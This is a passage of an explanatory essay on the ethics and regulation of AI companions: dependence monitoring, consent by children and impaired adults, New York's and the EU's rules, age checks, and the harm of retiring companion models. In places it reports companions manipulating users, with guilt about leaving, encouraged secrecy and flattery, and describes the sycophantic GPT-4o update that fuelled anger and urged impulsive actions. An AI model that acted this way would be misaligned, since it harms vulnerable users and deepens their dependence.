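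The case for measuring dependence and wellbeing during use is that the provider already processes every message. If it uses those messages to make the agent more engaging, it seems perverse for it to cite privacy when asked whether the engagement is hurting people. The provider can see that someone is using the agent more each week without collecting any more data about them.

Many users confide in an agent because they think nobody is keeping notes on them. A score for emotional dependence is new private information about them, which they never typed and might not want to exist. It could leak or come out in a divorce case. A sales team could also use it to identify which customers would find it hardest to refuse a price rise.

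A provider can avoid much of the conflict between measuring dependence and protecting privacy by separating research on its product from action on individual users. To learn whether a new feature makes people dependent, it needs to survey a random sample of consenting users, but it doesn't need their names or conversations. Some users will decline, so the provider should report how many did and how their usage compared with respondents' usage.

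A provider needs information about a particular user to help them, but it can begin with the least revealing kind. It can detect abandoned pauses and a sharp rise in late-night use without anyone reading the user's messages. The app could calculate the score on the user's own phone, show it only to them and delete it after a month. Users who want closer monitoring, perhaps because they have had trouble stopping before, can switch it on.

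This would catch fewer dependent users than reading everything. That seems acceptable for dependence, where the first response is only a question, but it would be harder to accept for suicide risk. Whichever system it chooses, the provider should keep the scores from anyone who sets prices, writes notifications or sells upgrades.

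## Children and others whose consent may not count

Joan's teenage nephew could borrow her tablet, switch on the romance setting and say that he accepts the risks. Even if he understands them as well as she did, his agreement wouldn't give the provider the permission that hers did.

### Why a child's agreement authorises less

Valid consent has to be informed, voluntary, competent and open to withdrawal. A six-year-old plainly isn't competent to agree to a relationship with a commercial product. Lack of competence is a weaker reason to discount the consent of a bright 15-year-old who can describe how a language model works. Competence also depends on the decision. Since the Gillick case of 1985, English law has allowed doctors to treat a child under 16 without the parents' agreement if the child understands the treatment well enough.

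AI companionship is harder for a teenager to judge than many medical treatments. An adult who prefers a companion that never argues has some idea what she is giving up, but a 13-year-old who has never made up with a friend after a quarrel does not. The case for letting adults take emotional risks also depends on adults having settled values that others should respect. Children are still forming their values, and a companion they talk to every night may influence them.

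A fixed age limit is crude, since some 17-year-olds choose more wisely than some 40-year-olds. But the alternative is for the provider to decide which children are mature enough, and the provider would earn money from each child it approved.

A child's refusal should count for more than a child's agreement. Researchers who run trials with children normally ask for the child's assent as well as the parents' permission. Similarly, a 12-year-old should be able to delete an AI companion or turn off its memory without asking anyone.

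### What parents can agree to

Parents' authority over their children exists for the children's benefit. A father who signs a form for a climbing trip accepts the risk that his daughter might break her arm, but he doesn't release the instructor from the duty to check the rope. Likewise, a parent can let a child use a conversational agent, limit the hours and approve spending, but can't authorise the provider to make the child feel guilty about logging off, because that benefits only the provider.

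Eurochild (2026), a children's rights network, notes that EU data protection law requires verified parental consent to process the data of children below a threshold age, which ranges from 13 to 16. This consent covers only data processing, not a child's friendship with an AI.

Lawmakers often propose to rely on parents. In the United States, the CHATBOT Act, a bill that hasn't become law, would require family accounts for children under 13, according to a summary by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that providers would also have to notify a parent when they know that a user is a teenager. Members of the European Parliament have proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents authorise earlier use (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

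Parents may be poorly informed themselves. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it.

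Parental controls can also expose a child who confides in an agent about a parent. Showing parents the hours of use and any spending, but not the messages, would reduce that risk.

### Adults who cannot weigh the decision

For adults, by contrast, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise choice isn't proof of incapacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Designers can use the same criteria even where the law differs.

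A woman with dementia might enjoy talking to an agent every afternoon but forget each day that it is a program. She may be able to choose a conversation now but not to agree to a year's subscription. Whoever makes the larger decision for her should consider what she wanted before she became ill and whether she seems pleased or upset afterwards. They can't authorize the agent to pretend to be her late husband merely because it keeps her quiet.

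A person with psychosis may know that the agent is an AI and still be unable to weigh what it tells them. If a man believes the agent is sending him secret instructions, his earlier consent to role play doesn't excuse the provider for playing along. The provider can't diagnose him from a transcript, but it doesn't need a diagnosis to stop the agent from confirming the belief. The agent can drop the role play, talk plainly and suggest that he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts.

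A crisis may impair someone's judgement for only one night. Tobey and colleagues note that several of the suicide protocols required by state companion laws also cover severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. During a crisis, the provider should also postpone anything that needs fresh consent. For example, it shouldn't offer to unlock voice calls for someone who has just written that life isn't worth living.

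### Vulnerability that develops during use

Checks at sign-up can't find a vulnerability that develops later. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call this emergent vulnerability. The law usually protects people because of their group, such as a racial minority; their capacities, as with children; or their situation, as with consumers buying goods. In each case, lawmakers have to identify the vulnerability in advance. A confident man with plenty of friends fits none of the special categories when he downloads a companion chatbot, but he may become vulnerable through months of conversation.

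Teo and colleagues describe several ways a user can be harmed. A user may neglect their own needs to look after the agent's apparent ones, or pay for a kind of relationship that people don't normally buy. The agent may also keep agreeing with the user, creating what they call an "echo chamber of one". Researchers can study echo chambers on social media because the posts are public, but they can't see this one. These harms can occur without anyone at the company intending them, which makes them hard to cover under laws against manipulation.

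This is a good argument against relying on a screening quiz, but it would go too far to say that every vulnerability cancels consent, because anybody who loves someone is vulnerable to them. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that many users benefit from companions, and they call for long-term research and more openness from providers, not a ban. In practice, designers can't treat an adult's original classification as permanent, because a user who passed every check in January may need a different response in July.

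### The Character.AI cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to draw children into intense relationships, that the chatbots had sexual conversations with her son, and that the app failed to protect him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The defendants argued that the right to free speech protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed.

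Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits. In January 2026, court filings showed that the companies had agreed to settle with the families. The filings didn't disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the app had caused a death. The settlements leave open who is legally responsible for such harm. Teo and colleagues say neither American nor European law answers that question clearly.

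On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November, while still letting them make things such as stories and videos with its characters. The ban removed the main feature in dispute but did not settle whether a safer version for teenagers was possible.

### What teenagers describe

The Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues gives some idea of what teenagers would want from a safer version. The team started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, extracted 17,053 quotations from the posts that seemed relevant to teenagers, and used software to help sort the quotations into 53 topics. Users described finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing difficult conversations. They also described neglecting schoolwork, replacing friends with agents, and encountering characters that turned romantic or sexual when they didn't want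 it.

The researchers say users sense a mutual relationship because the agent responds to what they have just said, seems to share a past with them, and comes across as somebody in particular. They want user-controlled memory, portable data, help with leaving, and agents that respect the boundaries users set.

The study can't show how common any of these experiences are, because its search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. Its recommendations aim to give young users more control, whereas the new laws mostly take certain features away from them.

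### New York's restricted features

New York's law is the more detailed. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that providers must withhold from minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. Some of the features are harms that hardly anyone would defend, including sexually explicit material, encouragement of self-harm, and advice to keep conversations secret or avoid seeking help. Others are normal parts of a companion:

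- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions, making emotional appeals or flattering the user
- asking about feelings without being prompted
- using health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago

The definition covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it includes general assistants. On a plain reading, a homework bot couldn't play Marie Curie for a 14-year-old or call itself "your tutor". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover tutoring and accessibility tools. The exemption for research or technical assistance wouldn't apply to a tutoring tool that can also respond to questions on other topics.

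Brinsa relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the reply could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday, the chatbot might not be allowed to use that fact on Tuesday to warn them about a chocolate bar, because the law's limits on memory have no exception for safety.

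The law doesn't let parents permit these features either, and it voids contract terms that waive liability. It treats the features as conduct that nobody can authorise on a child's behalf. That makes sense for features that encourage secrecy or use guilt, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that plays Marie Curie.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. Under Article 14, providers should avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", rather than follow a long list of outputs (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

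| | New York's S9051B | Proposed KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet law |
| Main test | Whether a listed behaviour occurs "at any point" | Whether the design is likely to create emotional dependence |
| Memory | No use of older personal details | No reuse by default, except where safety requires it |
| Parents | Can't permit the listed features | Enable and control access for under-13s |
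| Evidence | A check that the user is an adult | Risk assessment before launch, then monitoring |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | Authorities that supervise the AI Act |

The European test fits the problem better, because dependence can develop through many individually harmless messages. A companion may remember that a child was lonely, say that it missed them and invite them back tomorrow. But a provider would have to predict the design's effect before launch, and Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. It is easier to test an agent against New York's list, but a single odd reply might break the law, and an agent could avoid every listed phrase while a child came to depend on it.

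A team serving both markets could test for the listed outputs before release. It could also run a longer study of dependence with families who agree to take part, and have a plan for any children who become attached.

### Checking ages

The KIDS Act and New York's rules both assume that a user might be a child until the provider has checked. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, the Act's duties would apply unless age assurance shows that the user is over 18. In New York, a provider may accept a user's own word about their age only when the user claims to be a minor, so typing a false birth date won't unlock the adult features.

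A provider can check age by inspecting an identity document, estimating age from a face, or inferring it from what the user writes. Documents are probably the most accurate, but they can connect a person's legal name to their most private conversations, and requiring them excludes adults who have no suitable document. A face scan doesn't require a name, but it gives the provider or its contractor a picture and will be least reliable for people close to 18. Inferring age from messages requires no extra documents, but the provider has to analyze everything the user says more closely.

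The Reddit study shows how often that last method might fail. Its classifier judged from a post's text whether a teenager had probably written it. In a test of 1,000 posts, it found 74% of the relevant ones, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the others. At those rates, an app with 10,000 minors and 90,000 adults would miss 2,600 minors and give about 1,400 adults the children's version. Months of messages might reveal more about a user's age than a single post does, but the study didn't verify authors' ages, so the real error rates could also be higher.

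New York's law limits the loss of privacy. Providers must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. Until the state's detailed rules are in force, they must also offer more than one method, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. These requirements do not stop Joan's nephew from using the tablet after she has passed the check.

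### What restrictions take away

In the French survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Some of them may have nobody better to tell. If minors were barred from using these agents, a gay teenager with hostile parents could lose a place to think aloud, and a rule that requires parental permission might expose him. Critics can fairly say that lawmakers count the harm an agent does but overlook the help users lose without it. Losing an established companion can also cause distress.

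One reply is that a rule restricting an agent's features needn't stop children from talking to it about their problems. New York's law restricts unprompted emotional questions, but it allows a direct response to a child who raises the subject. An agent could say, "That sounds miserable. Is there an adult you trust who could help?" without claiming feelings or friendship. This argument works only if providers don't respond to vague rules by blocking children altogether, which would be cheaper than redesigning the agent. It also assumes that a plainer agent helps as much as a friendlier one. The British trial found no lasting benefit from the friendlier agents, but it studied only adults. In Galissaire's account of the survey, half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. This difference can't show whether the companions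 were helping or hurting.

Disabled and lonely adults have a different complaint. An app that turned off romance for everyone who mentioned autism or depression would treat a diagnosis as proof of incompetence. People would soon learn to hide their diagnoses, including from an agent that might have directed them to help. Some of these adults may be at greater risk, which would justify offering them better information and an easy way to stop, but not removing a choice that other adults keep.

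### Which features to switch off

The more a user stands to lose, the more evidence a provider should need about that user before restricting its agent. A provider needs no such evidence to stop the agent from pleading with users not to leave, because they lose almost nothing. Taking away a companion that an adult has chosen is far more serious, and a postcode, a diagnosis or a late-night login can't justify it.

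| User | Evidence | Switch off | Leave on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None needed | Guilt about leaving, sales during distress, encouragement of secrecy | Other features |
| Under 18, or age unknown | The user's word that they are a minor, or no completed adult check | Romance, claimed feelings, claims of friendship, personal memory beyond legal limits | Practical help, kind replies, crisis support |
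| Adult in crisis | What the user is writing now | Purchases, new permissions, role play that makes things worse | Conversation and crisis support |
| Adult with apparent delusions | Repeated statements that the agent might reinforce | Agreement with the belief, related role play | Plain conversation, routes to human help |
| Adult with dementia | Signs that they can't retain or weigh this particular decision | Purchases, posing as a human or a relative | Conversation they enjoy, with a carer's support |
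| Adult who may be dependent | Signs in their use, confirmed by their own answers | Notifications and upgrade offers | The agent's usual character, unless they ask to change it |
| Lonely or disabled adult | Neither fact is evidence of incapacity | Nothing further | All adult features |

Restrictions based on a crisis should end when the crisis does. An adult who is individually restricted should be able to challenge the restriction with a person at the company. The company should record why it acted, but it should not copy the conversation into the record.

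Suppose Joan, an adult user, lends her tablet to her nephew, and he tells a flirtatious agent on her account that he is 15 and has a maths test tomorrow. The app should switch to the children's settings at once and explain why in a banner. Joan can repeat the age check when she gets the tablet back. If the app makes this switch because it has misread a joke, she loses a few minutes, but that is less harmful than letting the agent keep flirting with a child.

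## Changing or closing a service that people are attached to

A disruption is a change by the provider that alters or ends someone's relationship with an agent. Providers close services, replace models, remove features and limit how long people can talk. When an app switches Joan to the children's settings by mistake, she gets her companion back within minutes, but many users never get theirs back after a disruption. Providers most often give safety or the law as the reason, so measures meant to protect users cause some of these losses.

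### Three ways a disruption can hurt

Changing or closing a service can take away something that helped its users. The company Embodied designed Moxie, a talking robot, for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children, and shut the service down after a funding round collapsed. Children who had practised conversation with Moxie lost that practice, whether or not the robot ever cared about them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study which found that the shutdown put a heavy emotional and technical burden on families.

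A disruption can also convince users that the agent's care was never what it seemed. After the Italian order against Replika in February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play for all users without warning, and companions that used to flirt back replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, report that users wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The update was good evidence that the companions' affection had been a product setting, since the company could change it in response to a regulator.

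It is painful for users to discover that the companion didn't love them, but what they learn is true. The provider did wrong earlier, by encouraging them to believe otherwise, and it can't repair that by handling the closure better.

The third harm is discovering that a company controlled the bond. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After protests, it restored the model as an option within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such an experience may amount to deception, because users find that corporate decisions shaped a relationship that had seemed genuine. That seems right only if the provider hid its power. If users read at sign-up that the company might retire the model, they still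 lose a companion when it does, but the company has not deceived them about its control.

People can suffer one of these harms without the others. The companion app Soulmate closed later in 2023, after about a week's notice. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, questioned 58 of its users around the time of the shutdown. Most experienced the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Banks told Scientific American that they knew the chatbot wasn't a person and expressed something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". They grieved even though they learned nothing new about the chatbot from the closure.

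According to Syracuse University, a few users were only disappointed while others were distraught, and Banks worries that people will grieve without support if nobody around them recognises the loss.

### Grief and protest

Users' anger at the Replika update is unusually well documented. De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. People were posting more overall, but the share of negative posts also rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

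This is strong evidence that the update upset the forums' users. It is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that their mental health deteriorated, because a program that detects sad or angry posts doesn't measure whether the writer is briefly upset or ill.

The protests over GPT-4o were about rights as well as grief. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai examined 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wished they could have said goodbye. Another complained, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

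Lai then tested whether posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to demand rights. Rights language appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 15% of the rest. It appeared in 52% of posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", though only 31 posts did. Grief was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. The study can't show that a choice of models would have prevented the protest, and its posts came from only 381 accounts. But it suggests that even if a provider made the new model kinder, users could still complain that it hadn't asked them about the change.

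Soulmate's users and GPT-4o's also differed in what they thought they could save. Most of the people Banks questioned recorded their companion's persona, often with the companion's help, so they could recreate it on another platform. By contrast, one #Keep4o user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, only the original model could be Rui, so saved conversations could not recreate him. Lai argues that people who see a companion this way protest because they can't switch to another service without losing the companion.

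### Thirty disruptions compared

Studies of single events can't show why some disruptions hurt more than others. In a study that appeared in September 2026, Do and colleagues therefore compiled 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and sorted them into six types. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companion services, and three were general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT.

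| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The service, companion or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| Users got less time, fewer messages or a shorter history | 7 | Chai tested showing only the last 14 days of chat |
| New limits narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romance for teenagers |
| A different model ran the same companion | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 made characters seem less like themselves |
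| Users lost one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |

The team also rated each event high or low on four risk factors. It chose factors that a provider can assess before making a change, so that they could help with planning:

- **Relational discontinuity** is high if the change removes or severely restricts something that users relied on to keep up the relationship. This was true of 22 events.
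- **Population vulnerability** is high if the change directly affects a group such as children or people using a mental health service. Nine events did. Loneliness among ordinary users doesn't count, because a provider can't establish it for everyone in advance.
- **Communication deficit** is high if users don't get adequate information beforehand about what will change and when. This applied to 20 events.
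- **Transition-support deficit** is high if the provider offers no practical help, such as an export of conversations, a refund or a farewell. In 22 events, it offered none.

These factors distinguish events that look alike. All 11 disappearances ended a relationship, but five came with adequate notice and three with practical help. Small changes can also rate high. GPT-4o's removal rated high even though ChatGPT continued. Moving SpicyChat's users from an app to a website did not.

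### What happened in the forums

To measure the effects, Do and colleagues collected 7,096,739 Reddit posts and comments around the 19 events that had a clear date and an active forum. The data ran from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the tone and intensity of grief.

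The researchers then used an interrupted time-series model. This method works out the trend before an event, extends it past the event, and measures how far the real numbers depart from it. If lonely posts had been rising slowly for three months, for example, the model would expect them to keep rising and would count only the increase beyond that. In outline:

expected level = baseline + trend × days + background + jump + change in trend × days since the event

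The background term comes from three other Reddit forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and helps account for news or holidays that affect everyone. The model estimates all 19 events together so that one small, noisy forum doesn't dominate the result.

The table gives the immediate jumps. The ranges come from the published intervals, and each has a 95% probability, under the model, of containing the true value.

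| Comparison | Kind of post | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average disruption | Anxious | +10.1% | 0% to 21% |
| | Stressed | +5.8% | 0% to 12% |
| | Suicidal | +11.5% | −1% to 25% |
| High relational discontinuity, against low | Suicidal | +45.6% | 10% to 91% |
| | Lonely | +35.2% | 3% to 77% |
| | Stressed | +12.3% | −1% to 28% |
| | Depressed | +9.7% | −1% to 21% |
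| No practical help, against some | Lonely | +49.2% | 7% to 108% |
| | Depressed | +7.7% | −3% to 19% |

The percentages are changes in odds, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before an average disruption, about 22 would afterwards. Some ranges also include zero. The researchers kept those results because they limited how many of their findings were likely to point in the wrong direction, which is a looser test than requiring each range to exclude zero.

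Grief language became 0.23 standard deviations more intense after an average disruption. When the disruption interrupted the relationship, the language was even more intense, but also more positive, perhaps because people were writing fond tributes. It was more negative when the provider gave no practical help. The ranges for all these grief results include zero, so there may have been no effect.

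The extra loneliness after unsupported changes seems to have been brief. It shrank by about 3.8% a day, which would erase it in ten or eleven days. Users may have recovered or found another companion, but the loneliest may also have left the forum.

Neither vulnerability nor poor communication was linked to a larger immediate jump, but few events affected vulnerable groups, so the study could easily have missed an effect on them. After poorly communicated changes, depressed posts rose by an extra 1.4% a day, though the uncertainty range for that estimate also includes zero.

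### Why posts are not patients

A forum's language can change without any change in its users' health. On the day a companion disappears, furious users may post repeatedly, contented users may have nothing to post, and people who rarely visited may turn up to ask what happened. In the Replika case, a classifier could conceivably have mislabeled the moderators' own posts about suicide prevention as suicidal language.

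Do and colleagues say their results describe communities, not individuals' mental health. The results can't show how many users became ill, whether anyone attempted suicide, or how people who never post on Reddit reacted. The study also included only disruptions that had drawn a documented complaint, except where users lost access completely. It therefore left out harmless model updates that nobody noticed, so the average disruption in the table is probably worse than the average product change.

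The comparison between supported and unsupported changes isn't an experiment either. A provider that offers exports may also have treated its users better for years. But practical help is cheap enough that providers needn't wait for perfect evidence to offer it.

### When protection causes the loss

Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions, commercial trouble for 11 and product development for five, with one disruption counted under two reasons. The safety group includes restrictions that many people would support, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls that ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell".

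Companies often explain safety changes badly. All five changes that narrowed what users could discuss had safety or legal reasons, but none came with adequate notice and only one came with practical help. For example, ChatGPT began routing some emotional conversations to a different model, and users complained that this interrupted them. The switch might give a person in distress a more careful answer, but it might also make them feel that a stranger had taken over halfway through.

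Companies facing a deadline can still end a service well or badly, as the response to China's new rules shows. When the rules took effect, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features at once, according to Sixth Tone. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. This gave users time to try a transfer, though they doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew, since the two services' servers aren't connected.

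Children and suicidal users should still be protected, even though the restrictions cause distress. Regulators could reduce that distress by requiring notice and practical help in the same rule that requires the restriction.

### Making an ending clear

"Death" of a Chatbot examines how people make sense of these losses, using about 800 posts from five forums. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. They wrote of companions "trapped behind the Safety Layer" and tried to get them out by rewriting instructions or moving old conversations to another service. Users who thought the change was reversible could get stuck trying to reverse it. One kept reloading an archive, although the companion "will glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

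The researchers propose four design principles:

1. **Closure, not ambiguous loss.** Tell users plainly what has ended, and let them end things themselves.
2. **Restoration, not rumination.** Make room for mourning, but also help people turn to what comes next.
3. **Practice, not artificial intimacy.** Treat role-play as rehearsal for dealing with people, and label it clearly.
4. **Relatedness, not dependency.** Help users get in touch with friends and family throughout.

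A provider can apply the principles of closure and restoration when a service closes, but it would have to build in practice and relatedness from the start. The team's sample designs show a companion in the form of a cloud, which people expect to drift away. Once a user has reached out to a friend, the cloud suggests that its work may be done.

Nobody has yet tested these designs with users. Someone who likes their companion may not enjoy being told that they have graduated, and the researchers admit that some people have nobody to move on to. The principle of closure is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on a view of what a good life looks like. Keeping an old model available is a popular remedy that softens the loss, but it can get in the way of closure if the provider never says for how long, because users may go on hoping that the model will stay. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025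 gave people what they wanted, but also reason to think that protest would work the next time.

*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports giving notice. In its experiment, 26 people talked to an AI companion that either vanished suddenly or warned them first. Those who were warned felt less loss, especially less sadness, and the warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss not explained by other factors. The benefit was larger for strongly attached participants (1.55 standard deviations) than for the others (0.81). These effects are large, but with only 26 people, a few unusual participants could have produced much of the difference between the two groups.

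The result seems to conflict with the Reddit study, in which notice made no clear difference to the immediate jump. But the end of a short laboratory meeting is very different from the loss of a companion of two years. The Reddit study also used a single date for each event, so it couldn't separate distress at the announcement from distress at the change. Notice may make people feel some of the sadness earlier without removing it, much as participants in the British trial became sadder before they lost the agent.

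### Scoring a planned retirement

Suppose a provider wants to retire an old model in its general assistant on 1 March. The assistant's users are all adults. The provider plans to switch the model off overnight and explain why in a blog post the next morning. An employee objects that some users treat the model as a partner, and suggests 60 days' notice, a data export and a farewell.

| Factor | Original plan | Revised plan |
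|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High: users lose the model they know | High: they still lose it |
| Population vulnerability | Low: general adult users | Low: no change |
| Communication deficit | High: the explanation comes afterwards | Low: users know what will change and when |
| Transition-support deficit | High: no practical help | Low: export and an optional farewell |

The revised plan has one high rating instead of three, but the remaining factor had the most consistent link with distress. Do and colleagues don't add the factors up, so the change doesn't make the plan three times safer. If the link between practical help and loneliness is causal, the help would cut the odds of a lonely post just after the change by about a third, with a published range of 7% to 52%.

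The ratings are also easy to game. Either a refund or a list of helplines would be enough to change the last row from high to low, but neither would help someone who wants to keep a record of two years of conversations. The team should ask what its users would miss. An export suits users who think they can rebuild their companion elsewhere, but those who think the model itself was the companion may get more from a proper goodbye.

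The notice might read:

> On 1 March we will retire the model you have been using because it has become too expensive to run. We will not bring it back. Its replacement will keep your saved memories, but it will write differently and may not feel like the same companion. If you would like a last conversation, you can have one at any time before 1 March. You can download your conversations until 1 June.

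The notice says that the company made the decision, because some forum users interpreted a change as the companion breaking up with them. Its last sentence is unwelcome, but it may save people months of trying to recover something. The provider should include that sentence only if it is prepared to keep to it when complaints arrive.

The farewell should be optional, since more than half of the participants in the British trial left without one, and it shouldn't include pleading. Knox and colleagues mention a gentler ending from the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet that in some versions grew up, found a partner and left home. That ending is charming in a game, but telling someone who half believes the companion is real that it is happy elsewhere adds another false belief.

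If the assistant were for teenagers or people in therapy, the second row would be high in both plans. The provider should then involve parents or clinicians before the announcement, and have staff ready to answer questions on the day it withdraws the model.

### Whether providers owe continuity

Lai argues that a company that deliberately cultivates a companion-like persona can't treat retiring it as a purely technical swap. This argument is close to Manzini and colleagues' standard of care, and it applies most strongly when users can't move the companion to another service.

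Providers can have a duty to end a relationship with care without having to continue it forever. A therapist who retires owes patients notice and a referral, but isn't expected to keep treating them. Running an old model costs money, and providers couldn't fix anything if a single attached user could block every change.

Defenders of continuity can reply that they want only a limited extension. A large, solvent provider could keep a harmless model running for existing users for another year, charge them what it costs, and close it to newcomers so that nobody else becomes attached. There seems to be no good objection to this as long as the end date is clear.

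A provider that has run out of money can't do the same. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep the service running, or contracts that require the company to release its code. Embodied introduced OpenMoxie, which aimed to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's cloud service. Such arrangements have to be in place before the money runs out. Released code also has no company to maintain its safeguards, which matters a great deal when the users are young children.

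Another way to provide continuity is to sell the service, as Character.AI is trying to do. Dent (2026) reports in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that the company went into bankruptcy and found a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption", but that under-18s' accounts won't transfer. The News International reports in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) that the sale covers 21 million accounts. A court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

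The Character.AI sale would spare users a sudden loss, but it would also give what they confided to a company they never chose. Rijo (2026) reported in November that the draft contract included none of the nine conditions on the use of users' data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Character.AI says it is not selling user data to a data buyer. Even if that is true, a user who trusted Character.AI with details of her marriage has not agreed to trust the new owner with them.

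Some users won't reply when asked for permission to transfer their accounts to a buyer. Treating silence as consent gives their secrets to a company they don't know, but treating it as refusal may delete the companion of someone who spent the month in hospital. The buyer could instead keep each account locked until its owner logs in and either accepts the new company or downloads everything and leaves.

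The case against continuity is strongest when a model harms people. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said, as quoted by Knox and colleagues, that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Suppose a model like that has persuaded a man that his family is plotting against him. He may miss it more than anyone else would, and sincerely say that it is the only one who understands him. Keeping the model available for his sake would prolong the harm, and the strength of his attachment can't count in favor of keeping it, because the model helped produce that attachment.

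Providers may call a model harmful when their real reason for retiring it is cost. A company that retires a model for safety reasons should therefore publish its evidence, as far as privacy allows, and say whether it first tried to correct the behaviour. Correcting the model is better than removing it if users would still recognise their companion.

A provider may have to withdraw a dangerous model the same day, which rules out 60 days' notice. It can still explain what happened, let people download their conversations, and have trained staff available to anyone in distress. It should not offer a last conversation to the man who fears his family.
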